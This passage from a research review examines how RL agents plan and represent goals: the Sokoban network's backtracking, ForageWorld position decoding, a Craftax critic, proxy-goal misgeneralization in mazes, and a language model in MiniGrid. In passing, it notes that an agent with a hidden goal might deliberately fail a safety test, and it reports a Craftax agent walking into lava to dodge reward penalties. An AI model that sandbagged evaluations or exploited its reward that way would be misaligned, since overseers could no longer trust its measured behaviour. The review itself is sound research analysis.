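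The kernels encode the fact that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore regard them as part of a learned *transition model*, or knowledge of how each action changes the environment. By themselves, the kernels would extend a route through walls and past its target, but negative signals from the encoder and the entity channels stop the route at walls, at targets and next to boxes.

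### How obstacles prune a route

The same kernels can also erase a route. A kernel multiplies a square's value by the kernel's weights and passes the result to the next square, so a positive value extends the route and a negative value weakens the next square. When a route reaches an obstacle, the negative value there can spread back along the route.

The researchers show this in a 20×20 level with three important squares, which they call D1, D2 and D3:

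1. A route grows backwards from the target to D1, where it can continue upwards or turn left. Because it grows in reverse, the box-down channels hold the upward option and the box-right channels hold the left turn.
2. The linear kernels are stronger, so the box-down value wins at D1. The route grows up to D2, hits a wall, turns and continues until it hits another wall at D3.
3. The wall at D3 produces a strong negative value in a box-right channel. The forward kernel carries this value back from D3 towards D2.
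4. The box-down value at D1 weakens, and the box-right value that it had suppressed becomes active. The route now grows to the left and meets the piece coming from the box.

Taufeeque and colleagues call this a form of backtracking, the standard method of returning from a dead end to the last choice and trying another option. When they tested this explanation by making the negative values near D3 positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

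They repeated the test on transitions from 512 levels, selecting cases where a planned square's activation fell by more than half in one step, just after a neighbouring square's activation had turned negative. Making the negative value positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers suggest the short-term figure is lower because negative values in those channels also have other functions, such as suppressing competing directions. The long-term result is strong evidence that negative values cause pruning in such cases. But the researchers chose cases that already fitted their explanation, so the percentages don't show how much of the network's replanning works this way.

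### Two equally good routes

When a box can take several routes, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another at each square, while each channel reinforces itself. The strongest direction therefore grows and suppresses the rest. The long-term channels are not part of this competition, so the network can store a later move without interfering with the next one.

In one purpose-built level, a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. The network's activations for the two routes are similar at first, but those for the down-first route are slightly stronger, and over the first two environment steps they switch off those for the other route.

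A simplified calculation shows how a small lead can determine which direction is chosen within a few ticks. The numbers are invented, not measured from the network. The two directions start at 0.52 and 0.48 on the box's square. At each tick, each direction's new value is 1.5 times its current value minus 0.5 times the other's, limited to between 0 and 1.

| Tick | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 0.52 | 0.48 |
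| **1** | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| **2** | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| **3** (end of the first step) | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| **4** | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| **5** | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The difference doubles at every tick until one value reaches zero. Without the subtraction, both values would rise to 1 within two ticks and neither route would be selected. Taufeeque and colleagues found that both routes also stayed active in the real network when they set the weights between the box-down and box-right channels to zero.

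They also looked at saved versions of the network to see when this competition developed in training. They measured it by

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

where "self" is the average weight connecting a direction's channel to itself and "cross" is the average weight connecting it to other directions. The score rose from about −1 to +1 between 10 and 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the way through training. The researchers describe this as a rapid transition. However, the formula gives exactly +1 whenever "self" is positive and "cross" is negative, however small they are. So the score shows when the signs became right, while the weights themselves continued to grow afterwards.

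### Why long routes fade

The weights also help explain the failures on large boards. On a 40×40 version of the level with the dead end, activations faded as the route grew, and the route never extended past about 10 to 15 squares. The network was trained only on 10×10 boards, so its weights only needed to be strong enough for short routes.

Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2. The network could then solve zigzag levels up to 25×25, compared with 15×15 before. It also solved the dead-end level up to 40×40, whereas the original network had solved it at 20×20 and failed at 30×30. As in their earlier work on large boards, they used probes to choose the moves.

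A factor of 1.4 was too much for the 40×40 level. The plan got stuck in a loop, the network could no longer backtrack, and activations elsewhere on the board changed chaotically. Simple arithmetic shows why the range is so narrow. Suppose a route keeps 85% of its strength with each new square, so that only about 9% is left after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.2 turns 0.85 into 1.02, so the strength stays nearly constant. Multiplying by 1.4 gives 1.19, and the strength would grow nearly 14-fold over 15 squares. The real network limits its activations, so they can't grow like this for long, but they could become too strong for the negative signals to erase.

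This is one of the better tests of the explanation, because the researchers used it to repair a failure they had already documented. Scaling all the weights, or only the kernels of the path channels, worked less well. The weaker result from scaling only the path-channel kernels is a little surprising if those channels do most of the planning, and it suggests that other channels help keep a long route active. On much larger boards, routes fade again even with the stronger weights.

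### Whether this is search

In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They had found neither multiple plans represented at the same time nor a value for each plan. Four of them wrote the new paper, which describes a "bidirectional planning-like algorithm" that backtracks and calls the network a mesa-optimizer with a learned value function. In the slides for their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues repeat the mesa-optimizer claim but mention only "sort of a value function".

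Analysis of the weights settles part of this disagreement. In the level with two good routes, the network can represent competing plans at the same time, at least for a few ticks. The researchers' notes also describe one channel that seems to mark all possible paths to the targets early in a level. So the network does generate several partial plans, which the 2024 paper could not show.

DRC(3,3) also selects between plans, but it does so separately at each square. The stronger direction wins at a square, and the effects spread to neighbouring squares through the extension kernels. A conventional search program would instead score each complete plan and compare the scores.

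The hardest question is whether the network evaluates its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that it does so through the strength of each route's activations. An obstacle weakens the activations, the change spreads along the route, and the network chooses the route with the stronger activations. The strength varies from square to square along a route, so there may be no single value per plan for a probe to find, which could explain why their earlier probes found none.

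However, the strength doesn't measure how good a route is under the training reward, which every step reduces. The researchers tested this in a level with two routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7. They set the hidden state at the start so that each route needed two more squares to reach the target. Both reached it, but the longer route had the higher activation there, and the network chose it. When they changed the starting state so that the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one still needed two, the network chose the shorter one.

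The network seems to favour the route that connects first, even if another is shorter. All routes grow at a similar speed, so the shortest usually connects first, and the network can choose short routes without representing their length. The test used a single level and a hidden state that might never occur in normal play, but it distinguishes between two explanations that usually predict the same behaviour.

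An earlier maze network from FAR.AI finds routes with even less comparison. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about work done in February 2023, describes how the network solves loop-free mazes. It marks dead ends with negative values and spreads them to the nearest junction. If every branch it has filled there is negative, the junction becomes negative too, and the process continues until only the correct route is left. The post says the network is technically a learned optimizer because it can connect any two points, but that its range of goals is too limited for studying more capable systems. Unlike this network, the Sokoban network also has to choose between routes when several work.

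The network also differs from an ordinary Sokoban search program, which usually works with complete board positions and so can check whether pushing one box will block another three moves later. Path channels instead record all the planned pushes on one shared map, and nothing in the mechanism that Taufeeque and colleagues describe clearly represents a complete future board. This might explain why the agent occasionally keeps swapping two boxes on the same target, although nobody has traced that failure to the weights.

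The network's algorithm can reasonably be called "search" if that means growing several partial routes, rejecting those that hit obstacles and keeping the strongest. The 2024 definition requires the network to predict the outcomes of its full or partial plans and choose the one with the highest value, and the evidence doesn't show that it does this. The 2024 paper was too sceptical that the network forms competing plans, but its doubts about whether the network evaluates them are still partly justified.

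### Parts of the network that remain unexplained

The mechanism explains how the network chooses a route for each box much better than it explains the order in which the agent moves them. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain what determines when the network switches boxes. This is a large gap because moving boxes in the wrong order can make a level unsolvable.

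Some choices of route also look arbitrary. Moving the agent one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape can change the network's plan, even when the best plan stays the same. The competition between directions could turn a tiny difference into a different decision, but the researchers have not explained where these differences come from.

The 21 unlabelled channels are another gap. Taufeeque and colleagues call them "not very useful", although the regression showed that they contain some information about future moves. Many labels are also uncertain. The notes on individual channels contain question marks and remarks such as "unclear", and 29 of the 59 path channels mix several directions. One combined channel has a single square whose value rises steadily during the second half of an episode, and the researchers wonder whether it tracks time or expected reward.

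The clear pattern of forward and backward extension appears when the researchers average over many kernels, and they found it again in four networks trained from other random starting weights. But most of the individual kernels they displayed connecting box-down channels did not show the ideal pattern. The weights that don't fit the pattern may be noise that averages out, or they may have a function that the explanation omits.

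## Memory and foresight in agents trained in Craftax-style worlds

Unlike the Sokoban network, an agent in Craftax sees only its immediate surroundings, so its hidden state may need to record where things are as well as what the agent will do next. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, looked for both kinds of information in agents trained on ForageWorld, a survival game they built on Craftax. The team, which includes several neuroscientists, calls its approach joint behavioural and neural analysis. Researchers who study animals often record movements and brain activity together, because brain activity is hard to interpret without knowing what the animal was doing. In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit at every step.

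### The ForageWorld arena and its agents

Each arena is a grid of 96×96 squares, and the agent starts in the middle. It sees the 9×11 squares around it, about 1% of the arena, along with its inventory and bodily condition. Food comes from cows, which appear at fixed spots and wander away from them. The arena holds at most 108 cows, so a patch where the agent has eaten a lot has few cows for a while, and the agent has to go elsewhere and come back later. Lakes never run dry. Predators appear near the food patches and chase the agent when they have a clear line of sight. An episode can last 100,000 steps but usually ends earlier because the agent dies. The next episode uses a newly generated arena.

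Craftax rewards achievements, while ForageWorld rewards staying in good condition. At each step the agent receives

R = 0.1 × (1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5))

where sign is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. An agent with all four variables above 5, roughly half their maximum, receives 0.5 per step. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that the reward is positive only in this case, but their formula still gives 0.3 when one variable is below 5 and 0.1 when two are. So an agent that goes hungry for a while to avoid a predator loses only part of its reward. It also has to let its energy run down at times, because it can sleep only when its energy is below half.

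The main agent uses a GRU (gated recurrent unit), a simpler relative of the LSTM. Its hidden state is a list of 512 numbers with no map-like layout. The network has about 6.5 million parameters, five times as many as FAR.AI's Sokoban network. Training ran for three billion steps and took one to two days on a single GPU. The baseline version was also trained to estimate its position relative to its starting point.

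To test whether the game requires memory, the researchers trained another agent with a feedforward network in place of the GRU. It did much worse, often getting stuck in small loops and dying sooner. A GRU with only 64 units also did worse than the full-sized one. The feedforward result shows that memory helps, but not which memories matter, since even remembering the last few moves would help an agent get out of a loop.

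### Exploration followed by direct return

The researchers plotted the agents' paths through arenas they had never seen, with the networks' weights frozen. Early in an episode, the agent walks in loops that start and end near the middle of the arena. Each loop goes in a new direction, and the loops get larger until they cover most of the arena. Later the agent mostly walks directly from one known food patch to another, though it still explores a little and sometimes finds a shortcut.

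In the earlier conference abstract *ForageWorld*, Badman, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) report that agents walked directly to patches outside their view, including some they had not seen for hundreds of steps. This is the best behavioural evidence that the agents remember places. Since every arena is new, they can't have learned the locations in training, and the feedforward agent's failure suggests that they don't rely on the current view alone. The agents might store locations on something like a map, or they might recognise landmarks and remember which way to turn. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could not study landmarks in detail because they had no record of exactly where the trees, rocks and lakes were.

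They also compare the loops with published paths of ants searching for a displaced nest and bees on their first flights from the hive. The resemblance is visual and doesn't show that agents and insects navigate in the same way.

The researchers divided the paths into phases by clustering turning angles and step lengths over seven steps at a time. The phases were short-range, mid-range and long-range movement. Short-range movement was most common near food, and mid-range movement often coincided with predators. The researchers also trained agents that could not injure predators. These agents moved in much the same way as the normal agents and survived about as long, so the normal agents seem to survive mainly by avoiding predators, which the reward curves alone would not have shown.

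The foraging strategy appeared fairly suddenly in training. At first the agents stayed near their starting point for long periods. After about 20,000 training updates, or 1.3 billion steps, they began to travel much farther and make more tools. But the baseline settings also list update 20,000 as the point when the researchers began removing 90% of the network's weights, to imitate the sparse wiring of brains. This *pruning* may account for part of the change.

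### What predicts the next patch

The researchers then asked what determines which patch the agent revisits. They went back 50 steps from each occasion when the agent ate at a patch and compared the patch it was about to visit with others it knew. A logistic regression estimated the probability that a patch was the chosen one from the agent's history there:

P(chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where s is a weighted sum of the factors in the table. The regression covers 7,978 cases from five agents.

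| Factor | Weight |
|---|---|
| **Time since the last visit** | −0.598 |
| **Cows seen there** | 0.531 |
| **Error in the agent's position estimate there** | 0.095 |
| **Predators met there** | −0.093 |
| **Eating there** | −0.080 |
| **Time spent there** | −0.064 |
| **Drinking there** | 0.007 |

All of these factors except drinking are statistically significant. The agents tended to return to patches they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows. They were slightly less likely to return to patches where they had met predators or already eaten a lot. The standard errors suggest that the researchers put all the factors on a common scale. If so, an increase of one standard deviation in cows seen multiplies the odds of a visit by about 1.7, and the same increase in predators met multiplies them by about 0.91. The effect of time spent at a patch is unclear, because its weight is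 negative but the researchers describe a mild preference for longer stays.

Together, these factors predict the choice only weakly. The published fit statistics imply that about half the cases were chosen patches and that the model assigned the correct answer a typical probability of about 53%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The two largest effects also have simpler explanations. The regression doesn't include distance, and the agent can't be far from a patch it left a few steps ago, so the preference for recent patches may be a preference for near ones. The researchers also counted a patch as chosen only if the agent ate there. An agent that wandered between patches at random would eat more often in patches with more cows, so the regression would show a preference for those patches.

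The position error is a puzzling factor because the agent never observes it. The researchers calculated it by comparing the agent's estimate of its position with its true position. If agents do prefer patches where the error was large, they must be responding to something correlated with it, such as an internal signal of uncertainty or the distance from the start.

### Reading positions from the hidden state

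For the neural half of the analysis, the researchers tried to predict where the agent had been and where it would be from its current hidden state. They used ridge regression, which is ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large weights. For a hidden state h, the prediction is

f(h) = Ah + b

where A is a table of 2×512 weights and b is a pair of constants, so the result is a pair of coordinates. The training procedure chooses A and b to minimise the squared distance between the predicted and true positions, plus α times the size of the weights. The penalty is useful because some of the 512 units stay inactive for whole episodes, and without it their weights would be almost arbitrary.

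The researchers trained a separate decoder for each time interval, such as 20 steps ahead or 50 steps back. They trained each decoder on the first 75% of every episode and tested it on the rest, because hidden states a few steps apart are nearly identical, so a random split would have made the test too easy. A single decoder also worked across many arenas, so it did not depend on any one arena's layout.

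Positions relative to the starting point could be decoded better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future, but positions relative to the agent's own body could not. Decoding improved over training and was moderately better in pruned networks than in full ones, although both played about equally well.

Predicting an agent's future position does not necessarily require foresight, because where the agent will be depends heavily on where it is now. Suppose an agent is 20 squares east of its starting point and moving east at a constant half a square per step. It will be 45 squares east in 50 steps, and it was 5 squares west 50 steps ago. A decoder that reads only position and heading can predict both positions, and it will work about equally far into the past and the future, as the ForageWorld decoders did.

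Simmons-Edler and colleagues also found that the decoders used overlapping units for the past and the future, and that the overlap shrank at longer intervals. This pattern could arise in the same example. A decoder would add the expected movement to the current position to predict the future and subtract it to reconstruct the past, and this difference grows with the interval.

The chance level is described as the agent's average displacement. If this is how far the agent typically moves in the given interval, a decoder has to beat a forecast that the agent stays where it is. This is a fairly demanding baseline, but a decoder could still beat it using only the agent's habits. For example, the arena ends 48 squares from the start in each direction, so an agent near the edge will usually be closer to the middle later.

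A better control would be a decoder that receives the agent's true position, its recent moves and its current view. If the hidden state predicted future positions better than this decoder did, it would contain information beyond the agent's movement habits. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* compares its Sokoban probes with a broadly similar baseline trained on the raw observation, but the ForageWorld paper reports no such baseline.

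### The effect of the position objective

The network's ability to represent position also came from the additional objective. During training, a small output attached to the hidden state estimated the agent's position, and the training algorithm minimised

L = ‖p̂ − p‖²

where p̂ is the estimated position and p the true one. The researchers multiplied this by 0.025 and added it to the ordinary training loss. Biologists call keeping track of one's position by adding up one's movements *path integration*, and many animals can do it.

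When the researchers trained agents without this objective, decoding accuracy for past and future positions fell to chance. They conclude that the ordinary reward was not enough to make the network encode the agent's position. In their abstract, they still write that planning-like behaviour arises "purely through emergent dynamics". The ability to predict future positions did emerge in the sense that the objective did not directly train the network to predict them. But the network first needed direct training on the agent's current position, and the decoder may rely mostly on that information.

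Accounts of how the objective affected behaviour differ somewhat. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that removing it hurt performance in large arenas but not in small ones, and they add in an appendix that removing it had little effect on how the agents moved. Badman and colleagues had reported that agents with the objective explored more of the arena and had "clearer" representations of past and future positions, which suggests that the other agents had some too. Berg (2025), in *Spatial Representation Learned in the Recurrent Memory of Artificial Neural Agents*, a master's thesis from the same project, found that the objective markedly improved performance and let agents range farther. Berg used an LSTM instead of a GRU, which may explain some of the difference.

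If the appendix is right, agents without a decodable position still moved in much the same way. Their exploration and return would then have to rely on something else, such as landmarks or a representation of position that a linear decoder can't read. In that case, the decoded positions may not guide the main agent either.

Berg also built agents with a module that tracks position using a repeating hexagonal pattern, like the grid cells in mammals' brains. The module developed the expected pattern, but the agents learned no faster and did no better. A network can therefore contain a clear spatial representation that doesn't measurably affect how well it plays.

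### Whether the agents plan

Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) make stronger claims in a blog post with the same title as the paper. They write that the agent plans its visits to patches "up to hundreds of timesteps ahead" and predicts its future position "with high accuracy" at least 50 to 100 steps ahead. The paper reports only that decoding was above chance over that range, and its regression covers choices 50 steps before the agent eats. Neither analysis shows that agents plan hundreds of steps ahead, though they can remember a patch for that long.

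The post also acknowledges that behaviour alone can hardly show whether an agent is planning. An agent walking towards food may have planned its route, may be deciding at each step from memory, or may be following a simple rule. The case for planning therefore depends heavily on the decoding.

In *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, Bush defines planning to include evaluating different actions by their consequences, but the ForageWorld study found no sign that the network represents alternative routes or compares them. Decoders for successive intervals could trace a rough future path that somewhat resembles a plan, but nobody has shown that this path guides the agent.

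Showing that a particular pattern in the hidden state determines where an agent goes next would require a causal intervention on a trained network, and the ForageWorld paper reports none. The researchers removed memory, the position objective and the ability to fight predators, but they trained a new agent each time. These comparisons show what helps an agent learn the game, but each new network may have learned a different strategy, so they can't show whether the pattern determines where the original agent goes.

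The evidence from Sokoban is much stronger on this point, because Taufeeque and colleagues redirected pushes by editing the hidden state. Their network, trained only on the game's reward, had also learned to encode the planned directions. The ForageWorld result at best partly passes FAR.AI's first test for a causally represented plan, because it involves predicting positions instead of actions. Nobody has tried the second test on the ForageWorld agents.

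Both tests seem feasible in ForageWorld. Researchers could compare moments when an agent is in the same place and facing the same way but later goes to different patches. If the future positions decoded from its hidden state already differ, the hidden state contains information about the choice. They could then edit the hidden state to encode the other patch and see whether the agent goes there. To test memory separately, they could move a patch while it is out of view. An agent that relies on a remembered location should walk to the patch's old location first.

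### What a memoryless agent's value estimates reveal

Interpretability studies of Crafter or Craftax agents still seem to be rare. Apart from the ForageWorld project, one example is *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* by Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), who trained a feedforward agent on Craftax-Classic and studied its critic after ten billion steps. By then the agent completed most achievements in nearly every episode, although it collected a diamond in only 35% of 10,000 test episodes. Craftax-Classic therefore demands less memory than ForageWorld, where a feedforward agent did badly.

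Naderi and colleagues edited the agent's observations and recorded how the critic's estimate of future reward changed. One test used 3,483 moments when the agent was facing a diamond and had the iron pickaxe it needs to mine it. They made four versions of each scene, covering every combination of diamond and pickaxe being present or absent. The estimate was highest for the version with both in 95.6% of cases, compared with 25% if the ranking were random. A similar test with iron and a stone pickaxe gave 87.7%.

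They also swapped inventories between early and late moments in the same episode. The later inventory lowered the critic's estimate in both scenes in 89.1% of episodes. Each achievement earns its main reward only once, so a full inventory means the agent has already collected much of the available reward. The agent has no memory, but its inventory gives the critic a record of its progress. An agent can therefore behave as if it remembered something without storing it in a hidden state, and researchers who study recurrent agents have to rule out this possibility.

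Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic contains an implicit world model, because a critic that had learned only correlations would assign value to a diamond even when the agent had no pickaxe. But a critic can also learn from experience that the combination of diamond and pickaxe precedes reward, without representing what mining does. In the diamond test, the reward was also only one action away. The results show that the critic responds to the right combinations of objects, but not that the agent uses a transition model to look ahead. The researchers did not edit the network's activations or test how the policy uses this information.

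The agent's deaths are a more striking possible case of foresight. It walked into lava in 69% of the test episodes. The agent loses 0.1 in reward for each point of health it loses, so dying slowly from full health loses it 0.9 in total before discounting, while lava ends the episode with no penalty. Just before the agent entered lava, its food, water or energy was at two or below in 99.2% of cases, and the critic's estimate of future reward was negative in 71.8%. Naderi and colleagues infer that the agent enters lava to avoid the coming losses. Another agent, trained with a penalty of 2 for dying, no longer did this and collected diamonds more often. But the penalty would also have taught an agent that entered lava by accident to avoid it, so the low food, water and energy levels are better evidence for their explanation than the effect of the penalty.

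## Evidence about learned goals in maze and grid environments

The lava deaths in Craftax-Classic show how hard it is to infer a goal from behaviour. The agent may have been avoiding further losses, as Naderi and colleagues inferred, but training could also have reinforced a reflex to step forward when food is low and lava is nearby. The critic's negative estimates can't show which explanation is right, because the critic doesn't choose the agent's moves.

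### What would count as a represented goal

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that watching an agent isn't enough to identify its goal. An agent that keeps failing may be pursuing the intended goal badly or not at all. An agent with a different goal may still behave as intended, or deliberately fail a safety test, when that serves its goal.

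A 2016 result by Amin and Singh shows that experiments on behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal. The result assumes that the observer can see everything and design the environments, and that the agent maximizes its utility and generalizes perfectly. Small games meet the assumptions about the observer quite well, but the assumptions about the agent are harder to meet, because a network that has learned a mixture of habits and partial skills may have no single goal for the experiments to find.

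A network rewarded only for reaching cheese doesn't need to record that cheese is its goal, because its weights can simply connect the cheese's location to whatever computes the route. This limits what researchers can learn by probing the network's internals, since a probe learns from differences between examples. It can find the cheese's location because that changes from maze to maze, but it can't detect that cheese is the goal because that never changes. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing networks that pursue different goals in the same mazes, or by studying an agent whose goal changes between episodes.

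FAR.AI's two tests for a causally represented plan suggest similar tests for a goal. Suppose a maze contains cheese and a dish, and the mouse can see and reach both. Something in the network should predict which one the mouse will head for. Changing it should send the mouse to the other object by a sensible route from wherever it is. The change should not alter the network's record of where the two objects are. The edits to the Procgen maze network did not establish this last condition, because writing a false cheese location into channel 55 may only have changed where the mouse perceived the cheese to be.

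A network is a mesa-optimizer only if it also uses its goal to choose between possible plans. An agent could represent a goal and still reach it through a fixed habit.

### Mazes with two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three mazes in JAX in which they could set how often the true goal and a proxy conflict during training. All three are remakes of Procgen games that Langosco and colleagues had altered. Evan Hubinger and Matthew Barnett had proposed similar tests to two of these in forum posts in 2019.

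| | Cheese in the Corner | Cheese on a Dish | Keys and Chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True goal** | Reach the cheese | Reach the cheese | Open chests, each of which uses up a key |
| **Proxy goal** | Reach the top-left corner | Reach the dish | Collect keys as well as chests |
| **Levels where both goals agree** | Cheese in the corner | Cheese and dish on the same square | 3 keys, 10 chests |
| **Levels that separate them** | Cheese anywhere | Cheese and dish placed independently | 10 keys, 3 chests |

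Each maze has 13×13 squares inside a border, and each square is a wall with probability 25%. The agent sees the whole maze as a stack of binary grids, with separate grids for the walls, the mouse, the cheese, and so on. These mazes give more control over the conflict between goals than Procgen does, but the agent's network is feedforward, like those of the Procgen agents, so it has no memory to study.

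Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a level as *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such levels can never discourage an agent from pursuing the proxy optimally. A level is *distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy does clearly worse on the true goal. One such policy is enough because policies that are equally good at pursuing the proxy can differ on the true goal. For example, a mouse that has reached the corner can stay there or go on to the cheese.

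The classification is approximate in practice. Because the walls are random, the cheese is out of reach in about 18% of levels where it is in the corner and about 7% of levels where it can be anywhere. No agent can learn anything from these levels. In Keys and Chests, the exact layout determines how much collecting unnecessary keys hurts performance.

Cheese on a Dish is deliberately designed to encourage the network to rely on the dish. The agent's observation marks the cheese's position in one grid and the dish's position in six identical ones. This produces a clearer case of misgeneralization, but it also means that the agent's preference for the dish partly reflects how the observation represents the maze.

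### How one level in a hundred can fail to matter

Take Cheese in the Corner with the share of distinguishing levels, α, set to 1%. Suppose for simplicity that reaching the cheese is worth 1, the cheese is always reachable, and a corner-seeking mouse stays in the corner once it gets there. Out of 10,000 training levels:

1. In 9,900 levels the cheese is in the corner. The corner-seeker collects it and earns 9,900.
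2. In 100 levels the cheese is elsewhere. The corner-seeker earns nothing.
3. Its average return is 0.99, while a cheese-seeker averages 1. The corner-seeker has lost 0.01 per level.

If training accepts any policy within 0.02 of the best, it will accept the corner-seeking policy. If, after training, the mouse meets only levels where the cheese is elsewhere, the same policy averages 0, and its loss rises from 0.01 to 1.

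The full theorem also says how large the failure can be. If β is the share of distinguishing levels after training, and C is the minimum loss that makes a level count as distinguishing, some policy that training accepts falls short on the true goal by more than

β × C

With β = 1 and C = 0.9, the shortfall is more than 0.9. If only half the later levels are distinguishing, it is more than 0.45.

Whether training settles on such a policy is an experimental question, and even 1% of levels provides many examples. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran 256 copies of the maze at once and updated the network about 6,100 times over 200 million steps. If every copy gets a new level for each update, the network trains on two or three distinguishing levels per update and more than 15,000 in total.

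With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents in Cheese in the Corner misgeneralized until about 10% of the training levels separated the goals. Keys and Chests also needed about 10%, while 1% was enough in Cheese on a Dish, even though six grids represented the dish. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough in CoinRun, so no safe percentage seems to carry over from one game to another. Training for much longer helped a little in Cheese on a Dish.

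The researchers also checked that these failures came from the agents' goals rather than a lack of skill. The agents still did well when the intended and proxy goals agreed. When the goals conflicted, agents that earned little true reward scored well on a proxy reward that the researchers had never used in training. A proxy reward is hard to define for Keys and Chests, so the researchers counted the keys the mouse was carrying. Carrying more than three at a time suggests it was pursuing keys for their own sake, because there are only three chests to open.

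A mouse that visits the corner before fetching the cheese can still score well on this test, because the discount is only 0.1% per step and a 24-step detour would reduce its return by only about 2%. A very low score therefore means that the mouse usually never reached the cheese. Some attraction to the corner could remain even when the score is high.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

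Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing the training levels by *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets:

regret = best possible return − agent's return

An agent that seeks the corner instead of the cheese has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a regret close to 1 on almost every other level. An adversary that searches for high-regret levels will therefore collect the rare levels that distinguish the two goals and train the agent on them repeatedly. In theory, a policy within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any mix of levels, whatever the proxy goal was.

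Existing methods only approximate this. One keeps a store of 4,096 levels and replays those with the highest estimated regret. Another, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of such levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods avoided misgeneralization when 1% of levels were distinguishing. When given the true best return for every level, ACCEL was robust in all three mazes, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

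The best possible return is usually unknown, so the adversary substitutes the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely does well there by luck. The highest recorded return therefore stays low, which makes the estimated regret small.

The adversary also can select informative levels only if they occur in training or the edits can create them. ACCEL worked even with α = 0 when edits could move the cheese anywhere, but designers then have to build into the editor the variation that the training levels lacked.

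### What the mazes could show about internal goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues evaluated the agents' behaviour and did not examine their networks' activations, but one result bears on how the agents represent goals. They kept the wall layout and starting square fixed, put the cheese on each of 122 squares in turn, and mapped how well an agent did. Agents improved with more distinguishing levels or better training methods, but some generally successful agents still failed when the cheese was in certain positions.

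A mouse that uses one general procedure to reach the cheese should fail mainly when the route is hard. Isolated blind spots could also mean that the network has learned several partial rules, such as "go to the corner unless the cheese is nearby". Mini and colleagues' Procgen mouse behaved a little like this, since the distance between the cheese and the corner helped predict whether it took the cheese. However, the maps show only one network per training setup, and some blind spots may be places where the route is hard to work out.

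These mazes suit the comparison between networks described above. Ordinary training in either cheese maze takes about 40 minutes on one powerful GPU. Researchers could train one agent without distinguishing levels and another only on distinguishing levels, then give both the same maze. The two networks would receive identical observations but head for different squares, so the difference in behavior would have to come from their weights.

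Separately trained networks differ in many irrelevant ways, so a better experiment might take a network that seeks the corner and continue training it on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, until it goes to the cheese. Its internal layout would probably stay much the same, and researchers could see which weights had to change. If restoring a few of those weights brought back the corner-seeking without making the mouse worse at finding routes, that would be good evidence that the goal is localized. If the change were spread across the network, "the goal" might just be a convenient summary of how the network behaves.

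### MiniGrid and a language model as the agent

MiniGrid offers another way to avoid the problem of a constant goal, because its missions vary. An agent told to go to the red ball in one episode and the green key in the next must represent the mission in its activations, at least until it chooses a move. The hidden goals in XLand-MiniGrid vary too.

Joseph Bloom's 2023 analyses of decision transformers are an early example of interpretability work in MiniGrid. A decision transformer predicts the next action from recent observations and actions and a desired total reward. The user sets the desired reward, so researchers can directly vary part of the model's goal. But the model learns by imitating recorded play, so the desired reward may be closer to a description of the kind of player to imitate than to a goal.

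Arghal and colleagues used a much larger network, OpenAI's open-weight language model GPT-OSS-20B, which has about 20 billion parameters. They wrote each MiniGrid map as text, with one token (the unit of text a language model reads) per square, and told the model to reach the goal square one move at a time. The model reasoned in text before each move. They gave it the whole map because they had found that even the most advanced language models did poorly with a partial view and often backtracked needlessly.

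The prompt stated the goal, so the model didn't have to learn it from reward as the Procgen mouse did. The experiments test whether the model pursues a stated goal consistently and whether its activations reflect that goal, not how training instils an unintended one.

#### Rotated maps and useless keys

The researchers generated 300 maps, from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from completely open to maze-like, and ran the model ten times on each. A smaller share of its moves were optimal on maps that were larger or had more walls. In one set of results, 97.3% of its moves were optimal on the smallest maps and 78.7% on the largest. Every move was optimal on open maps, compared with 66.6% on the most maze-like maps.

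Reflecting, rotating or transposing the maps, or swapping the start and the goal, does not make the task harder, and none of these changes significantly affected the model's performance. They are a useful test for location proxies, because a mouse that had learned to run to the top-left corner would do much worse after a rotation that moved the cheese out of that corner.

Other maps contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. Only 2.8% of its moves were non-optimal, and 75% of those went towards the key. Many mistakes would take it nearer to the key by chance, so the 75% should be compared with a baseline well above zero.

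In the last test, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. A model choosing between the paths at random would do so about half the time, but this one might have favoured that path for a reason unrelated to the key, such as a tendency to try one direction first. Measuring how often it took the same path without the key would show whether the key made the difference. The success rate was 71.4% with the key and 75.5% without it. With about 100 pairs of runs, that is a difference of around four runs, which could easily be due to chance.

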